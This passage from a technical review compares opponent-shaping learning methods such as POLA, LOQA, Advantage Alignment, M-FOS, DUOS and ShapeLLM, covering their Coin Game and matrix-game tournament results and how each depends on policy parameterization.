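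The choice of partner may matter too. Zhao and colleagues measured scores between agents that had trained together, and such agents can adapt to each other. The four cooperative agents in the later study did poorly against POLA agents from other training runs. Agents trained separately with the same code and settings can therefore fail to cooperate when they first meet.

POLA's retaliation against persistent defection held up better. Against an opponent that takes the shortest path to every coin, the six POLA agents scored −0.03 per move, while an unconditional cooperator scores −0.31. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) also found −0.03 in *LOQA*, using ten POLA agents. Their LOQA agents scored −0.05 against the same opponent and about 0.3 with each other.

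LOQA's clearer advantage was speed. On an A100 GPU, its agents finished training in 2 hours, while POLA took 8 hours to reach its results. The exact ratio is uncertain because an appendix to the LOQA paper gives a time of just 15 minutes for LOQA's Coin Game runs.

*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* reports another Coin Game league with ten POLA agents, but it describes a game in which an agent loses 3 points instead of 2 when the other agent takes its coin. Under that rule, two agents that chase every coin each lose a quarter of a point per coin on average, whereas they would break even in the original game. Scores from this league are therefore not directly comparable with POLA's published scores.

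### Can an opponent profit by defecting?

Constant defection is an easy test, so Aghajohari and colleagues also used a harder opponent based on Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, this opponent simulates many continuations of the game against the agent's actual policy and picks the move with the highest estimated return. Because the agent's policy stays fixed, the opponent approximates a best response to it.

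The searcher always cooperated with agents trained by best response shaping (BRS), which trains an agent against an approximate best response to its own policy. It sometimes defected against POLA agents, and earned more against them than an unconditional cooperator did. Constant cooperation was not the best response to any of the six POLA agents, so a self-interested opponent that knew a POLA agent's policy would have a reason to defect at least some of the time.

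This doesn't mean the searcher earned more than two full cooperators would, because some of the POLA agents also stole from unconditional cooperators, which lowers the benchmark. The searcher exploited the four cooperative agents, while its games with the other two were uncooperative.

Games between the POLA agents and three BRS agents suggest where the weakness lies. Here an agent defects when it takes a coin of the other agent's colour, and the figures are estimated probabilities of cooperating:

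| Situation | POLA | BRS |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The other agent has just cooperated | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| The other agent has just defected | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| The agent has just cooperated and the other has defected | 0.69 | 0.16 |

The last row is a better test of retaliation than POLA's 0.14 in the third row, which looks like firm retaliation but includes the many cases in which the POLA agent was already defecting. A BRS agent defected on a cooperating POLA agent 72 times, and the POLA agent retaliated in only 22 of those cases. When the roles were reversed, the BRS agent retaliated in 798 of 950 cases.

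The 0.69 figure comes from only 72 cases, spread across six agents that behaved quite differently from one another, so it may not describe any one of them. But outer POLA showed the same weakness in the prisoner's dilemma, where its average network policy cooperated again with probability 0.45 after being exploited.

The searcher can also simulate the agent's real policy as often as it likes. Few opponents could do that, although one that played enough practice games against a fixed agent could learn much the same thing.

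### Why a short look-ahead can leave this gap

Aghajohari and colleagues attribute the weakness to POLA's imagined opponent, which takes only a few learning steps. An opponent that learns for longer can find profitable defections that the imagined one misses.

A calculation in the simpler dilemma shows how this could happen. At *f* = 1.1, a single defection after mutual cooperation gains an opponent 0.15 against outer POLA's average plain-table policy. Suppose the opponent currently continues mutual cooperation with probability 0.99 and reaches that state about 20 times, after discounting. The gradient on its logit for that state is then

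$$20\times0.15\times0.99\times0.01\approx0.03 .$$

With η = 5, the imagined step lowers the opponent's logit by 0.15 and its probability of cooperating from 0.990 to 0.988. Agent 1 therefore predicts almost no harm from its leniency. But a real opponent that kept updating this way would take larger steps as it left the flat part of the sigmoid. If the gain and the number of visits stayed the same, the ninth step would take its probability of cooperating below 0.5.

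Agent 1 never sees those later steps, because the imagined opponent starts over on every pass. In joint training, agent 1 can still respond once the real opponent begins to defect, but the searcher played against agents that had stopped learning and could no longer respond this way.

Looking further ahead doesn't fully solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues found that LOLA agents that looked many steps ahead tried to extort each other. BRS avoids a similar problem by adding a training term that raises an agent's return against a copy of itself. Without that term, BRS agents in the Coin Game exploited unconditional cooperators and didn't cooperate with copies of themselves. A better model of the opponent therefore can't alone explain why BRS agents scored 0.33 with copies of themselves, compared with POLA's 0.23.

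No experiment has varied the number of POLA's inner steps and then tested the resulting agents against the searcher. The short look-ahead is a plausible cause of the weak retaliation, but so are noisy gradients and the small number of games that reach the relevant situations.

### Larger grids

In the LOQA experiments, Aghajohari and colleagues also tested whether agents still learn to reciprocate in larger versions of the Coin Game, training three runs of each method on grids up to 7 × 7. On a larger grid, an agent may need several moves to retaliate for a stolen coin, so it is less likely to discover retaliation by chance.

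Returns per move fall as coins get further away, so they multiplied each return by the longest possible distance to a coin, which is 2 moves on a 3 × 3 grid and 6 on a 7 × 7 grid. Their strictest standard required a scaled return of at least 0.2 when agents played each other and at least −0.2 against constant defection. On the 3 × 3 grid, the first condition means 0.1 points per move, less than a third of the cooperative maximum.

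All LOQA runs met this standard up to 6 × 6, and two of three met it at 7 × 7. No POLA run met it on any grid larger than 3 × 3. POLA runs met a weaker standard, scoring at least 0.1 against each other and no worse than −0.5 against constant defection.

These results are better evidence of how much computation POLA needs than of what it could eventually learn. The POLA runs had at most 10 hours, and POLA needed about 8 even on the smallest grid. They also used POLA's published settings unchanged at every size, while the LOQA runs got larger batches than in the 3 × 3 league. Aghajohari and colleagues chose the strictest standard knowing that LOQA earned much more than the other methods on large grids. More time or different settings might have helped POLA, but it simulates 60 million moves per update on a 3 × 3 grid, which makes both hard to try.

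### The 2026 tournament

Lee and colleagues tested POLA against a wider range of opponents in tournaments of four simple games. Each pair of entrants played 50 matches of 20 rounds, learning between matches, and repeated this series 128 times from new starting policies. An entrant's score was its average reward per round across all matches, excluding those against copies of itself.

The POLA entrant was outer POLA, with a plain table for its own policy and an opponent model fitted to observed actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player scored 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. POLA came fifth of nine with 1.79 per round. LOLA, which also used a fitted opponent model, came second with 1.96.

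Some of the opponents need a brief introduction. M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG are agents that had already trained to influence learners. Reciprocator gives itself an extra reward for reciprocating. DUOS, which won, is a learning rule that Lee and colleagues discovered by automated training. The table gives average rewards per round when POLA met each opponent:

| Opponent | POLA's reward | Opponent's reward |
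|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.75 | 1.26 |
| Reciprocator | 2.28 | 1.24 |
| SHAPER | 1.59 | 1.61 |
| DUOS | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| LOLA | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| M-FOS | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| COALA-PG (reconstruction) | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| M-FOS, history-based | 1.09 | 1.11 |

POLA was hard to exploit here. No opponent out-earned it by more than 0.07 per round, and DUOS earned less against POLA than against any other entrant. But POLA achieved this mostly without cooperation. With M-FOS, for example, the two agents' rewards add up to 2.79 per round. Mutual defection gives a total of 2 and every other outcome gives at least 5, so both agents must have defected in roughly three-quarters of rounds.

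POLA earned its highest reward by exploiting the naive learner. An agent that defects on a cooperator earns 5 more than the cooperator in that round, and POLA averaged 2.49 more per round than the learner, so it must have defected while the learner cooperated in at least about half of all rounds. LOLA's result against the same opponent was much more even, with LOLA earning 2.90 and the learner 2.60. Excluding the naive learner would lower POLA's average across opponents from 1.79 to 1.51, and LOLA's from 1.96 to 1.83.

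The contrast is sharper in self-play, which the tournament scored separately on a scale from 0 for the lowest entrant to 1 for the highest. POLA scored 0.058 in the dilemma and LOLA 0.428. DUOS, the top entrant, earned about 2.93 per round. If the lowest entrant earned about 1, the reward for constant mutual defection, then POLA earned about 1.1 per round and LOLA about 1.8. In that case, two POLA agents would both have defected in more than nine rounds out of ten.

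### Matching pennies, chicken and the stag hunt

The other three games help show what kind of behaviour POLA learned. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ, so the players can't gain by cooperating. In chicken, each player swerves or drives straight. If both swerve, they earn 3 each, and if both drive straight, they crash and earn nothing. If only one swerves, that player earns 1 and the other earns 4. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt the stag earn 4 each. If one hunts the stag and the other hunts a hare, the stag hunter earns nothing and the hare hunter earns 3.

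| Game | POLA's score and rank | LOLA's score and rank | POLA in self-play | LOLA in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.79 (5th of 9) | 1.96 (2nd) | 0.058 | 0.428 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 (4th of 7) | −0.08 (6th) | – | – |
| Chicken | 1.34 (6th of 7) | 1.49 (4th) | 0.079 | 0.516 |
| Stag hunt | 3.60 (2nd of 7) | 3.55 (4th) | 0.782 | 0.554 |

POLA did well in the stag hunt, where hunting the stag together is best for both players and neither has a reason to deviate. In matching pennies, no opponent beat it by more than 0.01 per round.

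POLA did badly in Chicken for the same reason as in the dilemma. It earned 3.87 against the naive learner, which mostly gave way and earned 1.04, but only 0.09 against M-FOS, which usually drives straight. By swerving, POLA could have earned 1 in each round where M-FOS drove straight, and the naive learner earned 0.98 against M-FOS this way. Two POLA agents also did poorly together.

We would expect an agent that overestimated its influence to behave this way. POLA assumes that its opponent will respond with a naive learning step, so holding out for better terms looks profitable. In the dilemma, the assumed step was the same size as the naive learner's, so the prediction was close to right for that opponent. The prediction was wrong for all the others, and two agents that each wait for the other to give way end up defecting or crashing. LOLA makes the same assumption but takes only one step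 on its own policy after each match. The POLA entrant could take up to 5,000 steps, so it probably pursued the imagined concessions much further.

### How much does the tournament count against POLA?

The tournament's POLA entrant had a much harder task than the agents in the original outer POLA experiment. The original figures in this table are those for plain tables in the dilemma:

| | Original experiment | Tournament |
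|---|---|---|
| Opponent's policy | Known exactly | Model fitted to observed actions |
| Partner | Another outer POLA agent | Eight other methods, plus separate self-play |
| Updates | 2 | One after each match, for 50 matches |
| Imagined step η | 5 | 1 |
| Penalty weight β_out | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Measure | Policy at the end | Average reward over all matches |

The number of updates is unlikely to be the problem, since two large updates were enough in the original experiment. Averaging over all matches can't explain the self-play score either, because two POLA agents that started to cooperate after a few matches would have averaged close to 3.

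The smaller step size also seems harmless, at least at the start, because it offsets the tournament's larger payoffs. If the opponent flips a coin in every state, cooperating lowers its payoff by an average of 1.5 per round in the tournament's game. The imagined step therefore lowers the opponent's logits by 6 × 1.5 × 1/4 = 2.25 in the four states that follow a round. In the original game at *f* = 4/3, it lowered them by 2.5.

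But rescaling can't make the two games identical. Against tit-for-tat in the tournament's game, an agent that defects once gains 2 immediately and loses 2.88 in the next round, after discounting at 0.96. The loss is 1.44 times the gain, compared with 1.92 times in the original contribution game at *f* = 4/3. By this measure, the tournament's game resembles the contribution game at *f* = 1.2. The lower ratio makes reciprocity harder to learn, but outer POLA with plain tables learned to cooperate at both *f* = 1.1 and *f* = 1.25.

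The quality of the data is a more likely cause. A match lasts only 20 rounds, so if both agents play randomly, the opponent model gets about five observations for each of the four states possible after the first round. An estimate of a 50% probability from five observations has a standard error of about 22 percentage points. The entrant fitted its model with 50 small steps after the first match, but with just one after each later match, so the model could lag well behind a quickly changing opponent. The opponent models in the original experiments had far more data or no sampling noise.

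LOLA used the same fitting procedure and still cooperated more than POLA, so poor data alone can't explain the gap. But poor data may hurt POLA more, because an agent that optimises its policy almost fully against a model also exploits the model's mistakes, while a single gradient step has less scope to do so.

The entrant also combined parts of POLA that Zhao and colleagues hadn't tested together. Their experiment with fitted models in the one-step-memory game used 100 to 200 proximal steps for the imagined opponent and one step for the agent. The tournament version used one ordinary gradient step for the imagined opponent and thousands for the agent. Lee and colleagues mark it with an asterisk to distinguish it from the original.

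The tournament is therefore strong evidence that outer POLA can't be relied on to reciprocate with unfamiliar opponents when it has little data and rescaled settings. It didn't test whether POLA is invariant to how policies are parameterized, because the POLA entrant always used a plain table. It also didn't test POLA-DiCE or recurrent networks. Giving the entrant its opponents' true policies would show how much of the failure came from the fitted model. M-FOS, Reciprocator and the naive learner had this access in the tournament, but LOLA and POLA didn't.

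All of these comparisons come from researchers who were presenting a rival method. The papers on BRS, LOQA and Advantage Alignment share several authors, who tuned their own methods for the Coin Game but ran POLA with its released code. Lee and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since their own method won the dilemma tournament, but they wrote down nearly all their reproduction checks in advance, and their study provides the most favourable independent evidence for POLA. The searcher's success is the finding least open to this concern, because it depends on how POLA agents responded to defection and not on how well a competing method performed.

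## How do later shaping methods deal with parameterization?

LOLA depends on parameterization through two preconditioners, *M*₁ in the agent's own step and *M*₂ in the step it predicts for the opponent. Most later methods remove *M*₂ because they don't predict a parameter step for the opponent. Several still update the agent by ordinary gradient steps, so *M*₁ remains. DUOS, the learned rule that won the 2026 dilemma tournament, also corrects the agent's own step, but only in games with very few states.

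| Method | Agent's own update | Opponent's response |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS, COLA | Gradient in parameters | Gradient in parameters |
| Ideal POLA | Proximal step in policies | Proximal step in policies |
| LOQA | Gradient in parameters | Computed from action values |
| Advantage Alignment | Gradient in parameters | Enters through the opponent's advantages |
| Belief-based shaping | Gradient in parameters | Bayesian update of a belief |
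| M-FOS, SHAPER | Output of a trained network | Learned from real learners |
| DUOS, matrix games | Changes in log-odds | Learned from real learners |
| DUOS, Coin Game | Gradient in parameters | Little or no shaping |

SOS and COLA address faults of LOLA other than its dependence on parameterization. Stable opponent shaping (SOS), from Letcher and colleagues, interpolates between LOLA and LookAhead, which has no shaping term. This gives SOS convergence guarantees that LOLA lacks. COLA, from Willi and colleagues, reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual updates by fitting a neural network to both agents' updates until each is consistent with the other. Lee and colleagues note that both methods need the opponent's parameters. Both still compute their updates from gradients with respect to those parameters, so neither removes *M*₁ or *M*₂.

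### Predicting the opponent from its payoffs

LOQA assumes that the opponent chooses actions in proportion to their exponentiated action values. The action value *Q*²(*s*, *a*) is the discounted return the opponent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and both agents then follow their current policies. With two actions, the predicted probability of cooperating is

$$\hat p_s=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(Q^2(s,C)-Q^2(s,D)\big).$$

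Agent 1 can influence this prediction because the opponent's action values depend on how agent 1 responds to each action. For example, suppose the opponent cooperates with probability 0.5 in the contribution game with *f* = 4/3 and γ = 0.96. If agent 1 also cooperates with probability 0.5 regardless of what the opponent does, cooperating lowers the opponent's return by 1/3, and the predicted probability of cooperation is 0.42. If agent 1 instead cooperates with probability 0.8 after the opponent cooperates and 0.2 after it defects, cooperating raises the opponent's return by 0.05, and the predicted probability is 0.51. Neither prediction depends on how the opponent's policy is parameterized.

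LOQA also has no imagined step size η, so the strength of shaping depends on the scale of the payoffs instead. When action values are exact and both agents choose each action with probability 0.5, LOQA's shaping pull on agent 1's logits is 0.33, weaker than the immediate pull of 0.5 towards defection. Aghajohari and colleagues used payoffs three times as large. This triples the immediate pull to 1.5 but multiplies the shaping pull by nine, to 3.0, because both the opponent's response and its value to agent 1 triple. An agent that shaped successfully with one set of payoffs could therefore learn to defect when those payoffs are rescaled, even though rescaling doesn't change how the policies rank.

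LOQA does nothing about *M*₁. The table shows the first step it would take with the larger payoffs, as changes in agent 1's logits per unit of learning rate:

| State | Plain table | Mixed table |
|---|---|---|
| DD | −4.5 | −2.5 |
| DC | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| CD | −4.5 | −1.0 |
| CC | +1.5 | +3.5 |
| Start | −0.25 | +1.75 |

Two LOQA agents with the same policy would therefore have different policies after one update. This may do little harm here, since both agents start to reward cooperation and punish defection, but the result covers only the first update and assumes exact values. The published experiments used a plain table in the dilemma and a recurrent network in the Coin Game, so they don't show how LOQA would learn on a mixed table.

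Advantage Alignment simplifies this idea further. An agent's advantage, *A*, measures how much better an action turned out than the agent's average prospects in that state. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with positive advantages more likely. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* replaces agent 1's advantage with

$$A^{*}_t=A^1_t+\beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t ,$$

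where β sets the strength of shaping. The sum is positive if the game has recently gone better than expected for agent 1. In that case, the extra term reinforces actions that benefit the opponent. If the game has gone badly, the term reinforces actions that hurt the opponent. This rewards cooperation and punishes defection without any imagined learning step.

The formula doesn't contain the opponent's parameters, so *M*₂ is gone. Agent 1 still multiplies *A*\* by the gradient of its own log-probabilities, so *M*₁ remains. PPO can use the changed advantage directly, but its limit on probability ratios doesn't make an update independent of the parameterization.

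*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* also proves that LOLA's shaping term is a similar product of advantages under one condition. The gradients of the opponent's log-probabilities, taken over all actions and states, must form an orthonormal basis, meaning that they are perpendicular and have length 1. Networks generally violate this because their states share weights, and the mixed table violates it too. Strictly speaking, no policy can satisfy it. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the gradients for that state, weighted by those probabilities, must sum to zero, which is impossible if they are perpendicular and have length 1. The proof is therefore best read as describing an idealised opponent whose states don't interact. This simplification leaves out the interactions between states that cause most of LOLA's troubles with parameterization.

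Advantage Alignment also leaves Nash equilibria in place, because its extra term adds nothing to the gradient there. LOLA can move the points where learning stops, and *M*₂ affects how far. With Advantage Alignment, the agent's parameterization can still influence which equilibrium it reaches.

### Advantage Alignment in an investment simulation

Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a much larger problem in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*. They used InvestESG, a simulation of 100 years in which companies decide how much capital to spend on mitigating climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. The standard version has five companies and three investors. For agent *i*, the extra term adds up the advantages of all the others:

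$$A^{*,i}_t=A^i_t+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t .$$

With the simulation's default settings, even strong incentives to invest sustainably barely changed the outcome. Duque and colleagues therefore made mitigation 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between private and collective interests. In this version, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than PPO, including PPO with incentives for sustainable investment. It also spent less on mitigation while reaching the same final climate risk.

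This is good evidence that the method works with networks in a complicated game, but it doesn't test sensitivity to parameterization. Under the method, all companies shared one set of weights and all investors shared another. The PPO agents didn't share weights, because sharing made them perform worse, so the comparison varied weight sharing as well as the advantage formula.

The explanation that Duque and colleagues give for the cooperation suggests another way for parameterization to matter. Early in training, the critic tends to underestimate returns because the policy is improving faster than the critic can learn. Past advantages then look positive on average. If their discounted sum averages *b*, the extra term includes

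$$\beta\gamma b\sum_{j\ne i}A_t^j ,$$

which gives the agent a direct reason to benefit the others, whatever they have done. A perfect critic would make *b* zero. Part of the push towards cooperation therefore depends on how quickly the critic learns, and the critic is itself a network that learns by gradient steps. Two agents with the same policy but different critics could get different updates. POLA-DiCE also uses a critic, but its formal objective doesn't depend on the critic's errors to encourage cooperation.

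### Shaping beliefs instead of parameters

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, from May 2026, deals with games in which agents have hidden roles, such as spy or ally. The opponent, called an observer, keeps a probability for each role the agent might have, and the agent chooses actions partly for their effect on these probabilities. If *b*ₜ is the observer's belief and ℓₜ contains the log-probability of the agent's latest action under each role, the new belief is

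$$b_{t+1}=\mathrm{softmax}(\ell_t+\log b_t).$$

Suppose an observer uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about an agent, which it initially thinks is equally likely to be selfish or altruistic. It then sees an action that a selfish agent takes with probability 0.8 and an altruistic one with probability 0.2. Its belief that the agent is selfish rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second such action raises it to 0.94. Networks that give the same action probabilities produce the same beliefs, however they are parameterized.

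The method differentiates through several of these updates, and a critic estimates how valuable the resulting beliefs are to the agent. The belief has only one entry per role, so it is much smaller than the opponent's weights. But the model describes how an observer revises its opinion of the agent during a game, not how a learner changes its policy between games. It offers no obvious replacement for *M*₂ in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where neither agent has a hidden role.

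The agent still takes its own step in parameter space, and one version of the method depends on the parameterization especially directly. It computes the shaping gradient once, from the weights at the start of an update, and adds an equal share of that fixed vector to each of PPO's steps. As the weights change, the same vector can have a different effect on the policy. If the network's Jacobian changes quickly, later shares could push behaviour in a different direction from the one originally calculated.

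### Training against real learners

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which also does not use an imagined gradient step. M-FOS treats each episode of a game as one move in a larger game. After every episode, the opponent updates its policy by its own learning rule, and M-FOS chooses a policy for the next episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning or a genetic algorithm trains M-FOS to maximise its total return over many episodes, without differentiating through the opponent's update.

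M-FOS depends instead on which learners it trains against. An opponent that stores each logit as twice a parameter learns four times as fast as one that stores it directly, and an opponent with a mixed table moves in different directions. If M-FOS trains only against plain tables, it learns how plain tables respond. It could then be more accurate than POLA against similar opponents, because POLA predicts the same response for every parameterization, but less accurate against other kinds of learners.

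In the matrix games, M-FOS takes both agents' current policies as input, but this doesn't solve the problem. The two policies determine the opponent's next gradient step if the opponent is a plain table with a known learning rate, but not if it is a network, since different weights can give the same policy. A shaper would have to use the past changes in a network opponent's behaviour to infer how it learns.

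SHAPER can in principle make this inference. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method, which uses one recurrent network whose memory lasts across episodes while the opponent learns. In one test in the dilemma, the opponent stopped learning after two episodes. SHAPER earned −0.8 per round, compared with −1.25 for a version without this longer memory, so the memory helped it notice that the opponent had changed. However, detecting that an opponent has stopped learning is easier than detecting which directions its parameterization favours.

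Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted opponent shaping to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Their method, ShapeLLM, trains one agent to shape another. Both agents are built on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and choose each action by producing a single token. The opponent updates its weights with PPO after every 20-round episode, while the shaper updates only after five episodes, to raise its total reward across all of them.

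The shaper's prompt contains the latest pair of actions and a count of how often each outcome has occurred. This summary is its only evidence of how the opponent is changing, since it can't access the opponent's weights or gradients. In the dilemma, the shaper earned 3.96 per round and its opponent 0.10, whereas two ordinary learners earned 1 each. ShapeLLM shows that shaping is possible without opponent gradients, though in this game the shaper exploited its opponent rather than establishing reciprocity.

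### DUOS: a learned rule for changing log-odds

Lee and colleagues' DUOS handles the agent's own step most directly. After each 20-round match, a trained meta-network outputs a change in the log-odds of cooperating for each of the five states. Its inputs include the agent's current probabilities, how often each state occurred, the opponent's actions and the agent's own rewards. None of these depends on how the agent stores its policy, so the meta-network outputs the same change for two agents if they have equal policies, the same experience and the same memory in the meta-network.

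A second network holds the policy itself, and DUOS fits it to the requested change *u* with damped Gauss–Newton steps, the correction for *M*₁ = *JJ*ᵀ mentioned earlier. Each step changes the weights by

$$\delta=J^T(JJ^T+\Lambda)^{-1}u .$$

To first order, the policy's log-odds then change by

$$J\delta=JJ^T(JJ^T+\Lambda)^{-1}u\approx u .$$

Here Λ is the damping matrix. Of the weights it has tried, DUOS keeps those whose log-odds come closest to the target.

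The mixed table should cause almost no trouble because the damping is tiny compared with the smallest eigenvalue of its *M*₁. That eigenvalue is 0.056, and Lee and colleagues' formula would make the damping at most about 0.000004, so the error would be less than 0.01% of the requested change, even in the direction that ordinary gradient steps barely move. Networks are harder because *J* varies with the weights, and a network might be unable to represent the requested policy.

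DUOS has no *M*₂ because it doesn't simulate the opponent's step, but like M-FOS, it depends on the learners it trained against. These included naive learners on plain tables, with learning rates from 1 to 10 in the later stages of training. The naive learner in the tournament had a rate of 25 on the same scale, which is equivalent to the fastest training opponent with each logit stored as about 1.6 times a parameter. DUOS still got this learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds by the last match. This is indirect evidence that DUOS can handle a parameterization that speeds up all of the opponent's learning equally, but it isn't evidence that DUOS can handle one that links the opponent's responses in different states.

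In the Coin Game, DUOS does not use its policy-space update because there are too many states to make a separate change in each. The version that Lee and colleagues used has two players and two coins on nine cells, which gives 6,561 possible arrangements before counting the agents' memory. DUOS instead sorts situations into nine groups by which coin each player last collected. For each group, it multiplies the ordinary policy gradient by a number between −1 and 1.

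After training, all these multipliers were between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS had become an ordinary policy-gradient learner. Its updates again pass through *M*₁ and also depend on the parameterization through the optimiser Adam. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of shaping to the restricted form of the rule. By contrast, POLA-DiCE can shape an opponent in a game of this size, but its approximation to a policy-space update requires far more simulation.

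### Has anyone repeated the equal-policy test?

Zhao and colleagues tested invariance directly by updating two networks that had the same policy but different weights. No later paper appears to have repeated this test with its own method, so the case that the later methods are robust to parameterization is based on their design, not on measurements. That case is strongest for DUOS in small games, where one can calculate the remaining error. For LOQA and Advantage Alignment, it covers only the opponent's side.

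ShapeLLM comes closest to testing the effect of the opponent's parameterization. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave opponents the same starting weights but different action labels, which produced initial cooperation probabilities of roughly 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The equal-policy test would instead need opponents with different parameters but the same policy. The shaper earned at least 3.95 per round against all three opponents, so it can exploit learners with different starting behaviour, but they all used the same kind of parameterization.

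The missing test would be fairly easy to run with language models. ShapeLLM's agents learn by adjusting adapters, small matrices added to the model's fixed weights, and experimenters can choose the adapters' size. A new adapter normally has no effect on the model's output until training begins, so opponents with small and large adapters would start with the same policy but learn through different preconditioners. Running a trained shaper against both would show whether its influence depends on the parameterization it was trained against.
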